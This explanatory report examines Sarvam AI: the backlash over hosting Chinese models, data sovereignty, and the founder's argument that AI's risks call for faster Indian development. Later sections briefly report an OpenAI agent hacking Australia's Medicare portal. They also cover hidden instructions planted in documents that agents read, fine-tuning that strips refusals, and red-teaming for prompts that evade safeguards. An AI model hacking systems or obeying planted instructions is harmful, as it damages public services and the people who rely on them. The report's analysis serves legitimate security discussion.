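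The voice figure is harder to reconcile with what Kumar had said before. It averages about 0.96 million minutes a day over a year, yet in March he had spoken of "millions of minutes" of calls a day. Growth doesn't explain the gap, because the higher figure came first. At just two million minutes a day, Sarvam would have handled the whole 350 million between mid-March and 9 September.

More likely, the two figures measure different things. In March Kumar may have meant the busiest days, or counted all the audio that Sarvam's speech models process, while the September total may cover only conversations with voice agents. He may also have been speaking loosely. The September figure is safer to use because it is specific and covers a stated period.

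### Token Factory and the backlash

Sarvam opened its own token factory on 17 November. In July it had announced an inference platform hosted in India, as Kanchwala reported. The dispute was over whose models the factory sold. Business Standard's *Explained* (2026) lists seven: Sarvam 105B, Google's Gemma 4 31B, and five Chinese models, of which two are from DeepSeek, two are GLM models from Z.ai, and one is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

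A developer connects to Token Factory through one interface, chooses a model and pays by the token. Sarvam's software sends each request to a suitable group of GPUs, which process the entire prompt (prefill) and then generate the answer one token at a time (decoding). When a new request repeats part of an earlier prompt, such as a long document or a set of instructions, the system reuses the stored computation for that part. These savings are important to a company selling open-weight models, because competitors can download the same models and the company has to undercut them on price.

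On the day of the launch, Raghavan warned the Bengaluru Tech Summit about dependence on foreign AI. He said India was "exporting data and importing intelligence", much as it had once exported cotton and imported cloth, and was in danger of becoming a digital colony. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) attributes the phrase to him. He had also used it in March, and it should not be credited to Kumar.

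Critics online asked why Sarvam, which the government had backed as a champion of Indian AI, was selling Chinese models. Both founders answered in a Bloomberg interview, published in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). "We haven't changed our motto," Kumar said. "We continue to build AI models for India." He added that building models takes a lot of capital, and that selling tokens brings in revenue and makes the business sustainable. Raghavan said the chips were "entirely funded by private money" and that the data would stay in India.

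Kumar later wrote on X that Sarvam had used subsidised GPUs to train the 105B model, but served open-weight models "on GPUs we have privately procured, without any government support". He added that about 20 startups had received subsidised computing, and that India consumes a few trillion tokens a day and imports most of them.

On 25 November Krishnan said the government had found no misuse of its support. According to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), he said the IndiaAI Mission had paid for model-building, which was continuing with the trillion-parameter model, and that AI companies "also require a revenue model". He also said government departments were using open-weight models to keep data from leaving the country. The Hindi daily Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) called this a "clean chit", or full exoneration.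 Krishnan was more careful, saying the ministry saw no misuse "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on people's experience. He did not mention an audit.

The founders' account is still plausible. Sarvam had raised about $300 million that year, enough to buy many GPUs, and it released an upgraded 105B model on 22 November, so it had not stopped building its own models.

It is less clear how much model-building the token sales can pay for. Sarvam said it was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. That is about 15% of India's consumption if the country uses three trillion tokens a day, though some of the customers may be abroad. If Sarvam charged Rs 25 per million for all of these tokens, the price of output from its own upgraded model, it would take in about Rs 1.1 crore ($125,000) a day, or roughly $45 million a year, before paying for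 chips and electricity. That is more than twice what Kumar said the computing for Sarvam's earlier three models had cost. But most tokens in such services are input, which usually sells for less, and competition keeps margins thin. Token sales might pay for another model the size of Sarvam 105B, but they are unlikely to cover the trillion-parameter model without more investment or subsidy.

### What hosting a foreign model secures

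The founders defended Token Factory mainly by talking about data and chips, while the critics were asking about models, and controlling one of these does not mean controlling the others.

| Option | Where does the data go? | Who can cut off the service? | Who decides what the next model is like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, rented from Anthropic | To the American provider | Anthropic or the US government | Anthropic |
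| A DeepSeek model on Token Factory | To Sarvam's computers in India | Sarvam or the Indian government | DeepSeek |
| Sarvam 105B on Token Factory | To Sarvam's computers in India | Sarvam or the Indian government | Sarvam |

The founders have a strong case about data. Once Sarvam has copied a DeepSeek model's parameters onto its own machines, customers' requests go to those machines, and DeepSeek receives nothing. DeepSeek's own app sends users' requests to a Chinese company. Token Factory is therefore an improvement on the app, and also on American services if the worry is American law.

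Keeping data in India does not make it safe, however. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan describe underground markets that sell prompts and answers taken from inference providers for about $1,000 per terabyte. Some of it contains passwords for code repositories and the network addresses of core banking systems. They do not accuse Sarvam of any leak, but they complain that India has no mature security standard for inference providers, so a bank that moves from a foreign host to an Indian one has to rely on the new host's own account of how it protects the data.

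Sarvam only partly controls its computers. It owns or rents GPUs in India, and a foreign supplier cannot easily take them back. But in *Global Public Sector*, NVIDIA credits its own chips, networking equipment and software libraries for Sarvam's systems. The US government could block the sale of the next generation of chips as abruptly as it blocked Fable 5, and Sarvam's machines would then slowly fall behind. Sarvam acknowledged this gap in *Sarvam and C-DAC come together to build India’s sovereign AI stack*, where it announced an agreement with C-DAC, the government's computing research centre, to add Indian hardware and defined a "fully sovereign" system as one that includes such hardware.

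Hosting a foreign model gives India the least control over how models are made. This matters because, as Kumar said in February, a model's biases and values depend on how its developer trains it. By that argument, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI chose the values of the models Sarvam now sells. That would matter to an Indian ministry asking one of them about the disputed border with China. Sarvam could fine-tune a model to correct particular answers, but it would have to find the faults first. Sarvam also depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their best work. If they stopped, the copies in India would keep running but gradually become obsolete.

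Running other people's models teaches Sarvam's engineers how to serve a very large number of requests cheaply, which is part of the experience that Sirohi said India lacks, but it does not teach them how to train a better model. Sarvam AI advertises its platform as "developed and operated entirely in India", but six of the seven models in the catalogue, though operated entirely in India, were not entirely developed there.

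### The critics' best case

The critics can make their case without showing that Sarvam misused its subsidised GPUs. Public support helped Sarvam build the 105B model. The model and Sarvam's standing as the government's choice very probably helped it raise private money, which bought the chips that now run DeepSeek. The public therefore helped create the business, even though the subsidised GPUs are kept separate from those chips.

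They can also point to the founders' own argument that Indian models need large-scale use to improve. Token Factory offers developers several stronger models alongside Sarvam's own, and the only usage figure the founders gave in their defence was for DeepSeek.

Kumar gave his best answer at CII, before the dispute began, when he said that India could rent for now. Customers who want DeepSeek or Kimi will use them anyway, and if they do so through Sarvam, the data and some of the money stay in India. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, also took an optimistic view of India's position. But Kumar's answer works only if the renting ends. He has promised the trillion-parameter model by the end of January 2027, and if Token Factory's customers still prefer the Chinese models once it is out, he will have lost the argument about ownership, despite having built a good hosting business.

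Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think the questions about Sarvam are legitimate but would rather put them to the government. They believe India has picked a few champions without creating the conditions for an industry, which would also need companies working on chips, security, software libraries and applications. They cite an analysis by ThePrint of 304 approvals for subsidised computing up to 8 October. Sixteen approvals for builders of foundation models accounted for Rs 1,058 crore of the Rs 1,275 crore committed, or 83%. Researchers and students received 0.8%, in some cases as little as Rs 18.

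The percentages make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Training one large model takes thousands of GPUs for months, so a programme that pays for several models will spend most of its money on them even if it treats everyone else fairly. The number of researchers who asked for computing and were refused would be a better measure. Still, a grant of Rs 18 is hard to defend, and raising the researchers' share from 0.8% to 5% would cost only about Rs 54 crore, a little over half of what Sarvam alone had reportedly received by February.

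## AI as a security risk: his case for defence and faster development

In June 2026, after the United States restricted two of Anthropic's models, Kumar warned that India could lose access to AI it did not own. On 26 September he told a conference run by a news organisation that India must defend itself against people who misuse AI and should develop the technology faster.

Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks* does not name the event it covers, and no other report of the event has turned up. Kumar appeared with Mukund Jha, founder of Emergent, whose software builds applications from plain-language instructions. The article includes a video and a few short quotations from Kumar but quotes neither Jha nor a moderator, so its text does not show whether anyone challenged Kumar.

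### What he said at the conclave

Kumar began by saying that the immediate consequence of AI was its use by "rogue players", and he added, "This is a weapon system now." In the quoted remarks, he gave no example and did not say whether he meant criminals, terrorists or hostile states, though a fraud gang and a foreign intelligence agency call for quite different defences.

Kumar's other remarks were about vulnerability and cybersecurity, so he probably meant that AI helps people break into computer systems. But India's armed forces also use AI with actual weapons. Business Today (2026) reports that they used it during Operation Sindoor, India's strikes on Pakistan in 2025, to process data from sensors and weapons and to identify enemy positions.

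His remedy was "a defence layer" built on India's own capabilities, and he said government, startups and everybody else needed to take cybersecurity seriously. He didn't describe the layer, which could be software that searches Indian code for flaws, a system that watches bank networks for intruders, or something else.

He then argued for faster development, saying that "from the India vantage point, we should accelerate the pace of AI." He also said that India had to think about its vulnerability and that "it can go the other way if not regulated." He named no rule or regulator, so it is unclear whether he wanted rules for developers such as Sarvam, for their customers, or for both.

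His remark about the technology itself is the hardest to interpret. "Pacing the AI has multiple layers," he said. "Technologically, it is crazy with models deciding amongst themselves." He may have meant AI agents that divide up work without a person approving each step, or models that now help to build and grade other models. Sarvam AI uses models this way too. It had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 write the reference answers for the Indian-language test that Gemini 3 judged. Or he may have feared that people would lose control of AI. "Pacing" is also ambiguous, since it could mean slowing AI down or keeping up with it.

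Kumar's quoted remarks don't address whether advanced AI could escape human control or whether developers should pause, and this omission isn't evidence of his view. In February he had talked about the narrower matter of aligning a model with the values its developer considers important. Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of Infosys, had taken a clear position six days before the conclave, in Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026). Kumar's warning about rogue players is compatible with both Sikka's view and the opposite one.

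### His warning in February

At the NDTV summit in February, Kumar had said that AI was changing "much faster than institutions, countries can absorb change" and that "we are going to have trouble adapting to this". He expected the shape of job disruption to become clear over time. His response then was that AI should aim at the welfare of all, and that India, which already had Aadhaar and other public digital systems, could create a "public good" version of AI and offer it to the world. NDTV reports no proposal from him for slowing the change or helping institutions keep up.

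By September Kumar had a more specific danger in mind and a slightly more specific remedy, but that remedy depends on the institutions he had described as too slow. An AI system that finds a flaw in a hospital's records software doesn't protect the hospital until it installs a fix, which takes staff, money and permission to shut the system down for a night. If institutions are already falling behind, faster AI may simply add to their list of unrepaired flaws. He could reply that AI can also write and test the repairs. That is plausible for a bank with its own engineers, but much less so for a district hospital whose software supplier closed years ago.

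### Why danger might be a reason to speed up

Kumar called AI a weapon but, unlike most people who describe a technology that way, wanted more of it. The published quotations give his starting point and his conclusion but not the steps between them, which are presumably as follows. Rogue players will get powerful AI whatever India does, because the best models come from the United States and China. Defenders without AI cannot keep up with attackers who have it, and India cannot count on foreigners to supply it, so India should develop AI faster at home. This argument holds only if domestic AI helps Indian defenders more than their attackers, a condition Kumar is not quoted as stating.

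He has good reason to think that India could not stop the danger by slowing down on its own. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), published days after the conclave, cites analysts who said that India is not yet pushing the AI frontier and that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for the country. Delaying Sarvam's next model would not hinder an attacker who can download a strong Chinese one.

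Free Press Journal reported that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's Medicare portal and that the government was investigating, which suggests that AI can also carry out real attacks. If nobody told the agent to do it, the case is a better example of lost control than of rogue players. Either way, the target was a government health service, the kind of system a defence layer would have to protect.

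The June restrictions are the best support for a domestic defence. A bank that checked its code with Claude Fable 5 would have had to stop for nearly three weeks, while a criminal with a downloaded model could have carried on. Export controls on defensive tools therefore hurt law-abiding users most. Business Standard reported two weeks before the conclave that Kumar expected financial services to drive India's demand for AI, and banks are an obvious target for theft.

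But a downloaded foreign model would also have kept working after the cutoff, and a security team looking for flaws in its software now should use the most capable model it can run safely, whoever trained it. The danger Kumar described is a good reason to spend on cyber defence immediately, but a weaker one for spending on the next Indian model.

### How Indian AI could help attackers

Sarvam publishes its models, so attackers can download them as easily as defenders can. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 105B FP8* offers the 105B model under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. This version stores most parameters in eight bits each, so it needs roughly 105 gigabytes of memory and fits on two large data-centre GPUs. The 30B model can run on a MacBook Pro. Sarvam cannot monitor people who run either model privately, or cut off their access. It also cannot rely on the model to refuse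 harmful requests, because modest further fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

So far this matters little, because Sarvam's models are poor tools for hacking and an attacker would choose a better one. Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam 105B 1.5% on a test of terminal work. On the same test, Sarvam 30B scored 2.3% and INTELLECT-3, an open-weight model about the size of Sarvam 105B, scored 9.1%.

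A defender would do the same. On SWE-bench Verified, an older test of fixing bugs in real software, Sarvam AI reports 45.0% for its 105B model, against 57.6% for DeepSeek's R1 and 68.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Models this weak at the relevant work can't support Kumar's argument or the objection to it.

The trillion-parameter model will be a better test, since in July Kumar named cybersecurity as one of the fields he wanted it to compete in. A model that helps Indian banks find flaws in their systems can also help thieves find them. If Sarvam publishes it the way it published the 105B model, thieves and defenders will get it on the same day. Defenders will then have to repair thousands of systems, because thieves need only one unrepaired flaw.

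Sarvam could give defenders a head start by letting banks, power companies and CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, use the model for several months before anyone can download it. Alternatively, it could keep the parameters private and offer the model only through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse. That would be safer, but Indian organisations would then depend on Sarvam in the way Kumar does not want them to depend on foreign companies. A delayed release seems the better compromise, provided the defenders use the time to fix their systems.

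Kumar's unstated condition is more plausible for speech than for hacking. Foreign AI has long been weaker in Indian languages than in English, which has probably given Indians some accidental protection from automated telephone fraud. A fraudster posing as a police officer can afford Sarvam's cheap voice agents as easily as a company serving farmers can. But a defender also needs a tool that works well in Odia or Kannada to recognise a fraudulent call in those languages, and a foreign tool may not. As long as Sarvam sells speech as a service, it can also trace abusive customers and cut them off.

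He may have meant that India should use AI more quickly, as well as develop it. Wider use creates more targets, even if no attacker ever touches an Indian model. In February Kumar had promoted a platform, costing about Rs 1,000 a month, that let people build software by describing what they wanted. Many of them will be unable to read the code or check it for security flaws. Companies are also giving AI agents access to email and customer accounts, and attackers can hide instructions in documents the agents read. A defence layer would have to grow at least as fast as this software.

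### Sarvam's safety testing

Sarvam AI has outlined how it trained its 30B and 105B models to be safe. It assembled examples of standard and India-specific risks, guided by an internal specification of how the models should behave. That specification drew on those published by leading AI companies. Sarvam added hostile prompts found through automated red-teaming, in which software searches for requests that get past a model's safeguards. It then fine-tuned the models on these prompts paired with safe answers.

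This method is sensible, but a description of the training does not show how well it worked. The benchmark tables Sarvam published with the models cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, instruction following and tool use. They have no figures for how often the models refuse harmful requests or how much they would help someone attack a network.

On 1 December Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, introduced a Safety Index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. One of its five parts tests whether models keep refusing when users try common tricks for getting around refusals. For an open-weight model, a test of dangerous abilities matters more, because attackers can remove refusals much more easily than they can add new skills. Sarvam should publish the results of both kinds of test before it releases the weights of a model it has trained for cybersecurity.

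### Regulation and the military

The Indian government has begun to set up bodies that could do such testing. Its AI Governance Guidelines, which Free Press Journal dates to 2026, proposed an AI Safety Institute, a governance group and a committee of experts on technology and policy. The IndiaAI Mission also has a "Safe and Trusted AI" programme, which covers bias, privacy, explaining how models reach their answers, risk assessment and machine unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a trained model).

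Much of this work is meant to make ordinary AI systems fairer and easier to understand. Risk assessment and unlearning could also help against rogue players if developers used them to find and remove the most dangerous knowledge before publishing a model. The Safety Institute would be well placed to test Sarvam's trillion-parameter model, which the IndiaAI Mission is supporting. But the newspaper doesn't mention the institute having any power to delay a release, and without that power it could only advise.

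Other Indian security analysts see the same danger but put more weight on rules. *India's AI Gambit*, a report from the New Delhi think tank NatStrat, warns that terrorists and other "rogue" actors could use AI to make chemical or biological weapons or to undermine cybersecurity. It recommends that India work towards rules against such misuse. It argues that India can demand responsible behaviour from the leading AI developers because the country supplies them with customers, talent and data.

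That gives India an option besides matching the leaders' speed, although its bargaining power did not prevent the June cutoff. Rules also take years to negotiate, and criminals will ignore them. India would be wise to pursue both rules and defences, and Kumar might agree, judging by his brief comment on regulation.

His company has a commercial interest in the defence half of that programme. The armed forces were already looking for AI. *CLAWS–Hughes Converse 2026* (Pilania and Anthal, 2026) describes a July conference of military officers, policymakers and industry leaders on AI for national security. A month after Kumar's warning, the headquarters that coordinates the army, navy and air force signed an agreement with Sarvam. *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (Hindustan Times, 2026) lists AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support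 among the areas of collaboration.

The agreement is a reason to examine Kumar's advice closely, but it doesn't make the advice wrong. The areas listed are mostly the work of a military headquarters, so somebody else will have to pay to protect the hospitals, small companies and local governments that are least able to defend themselves.
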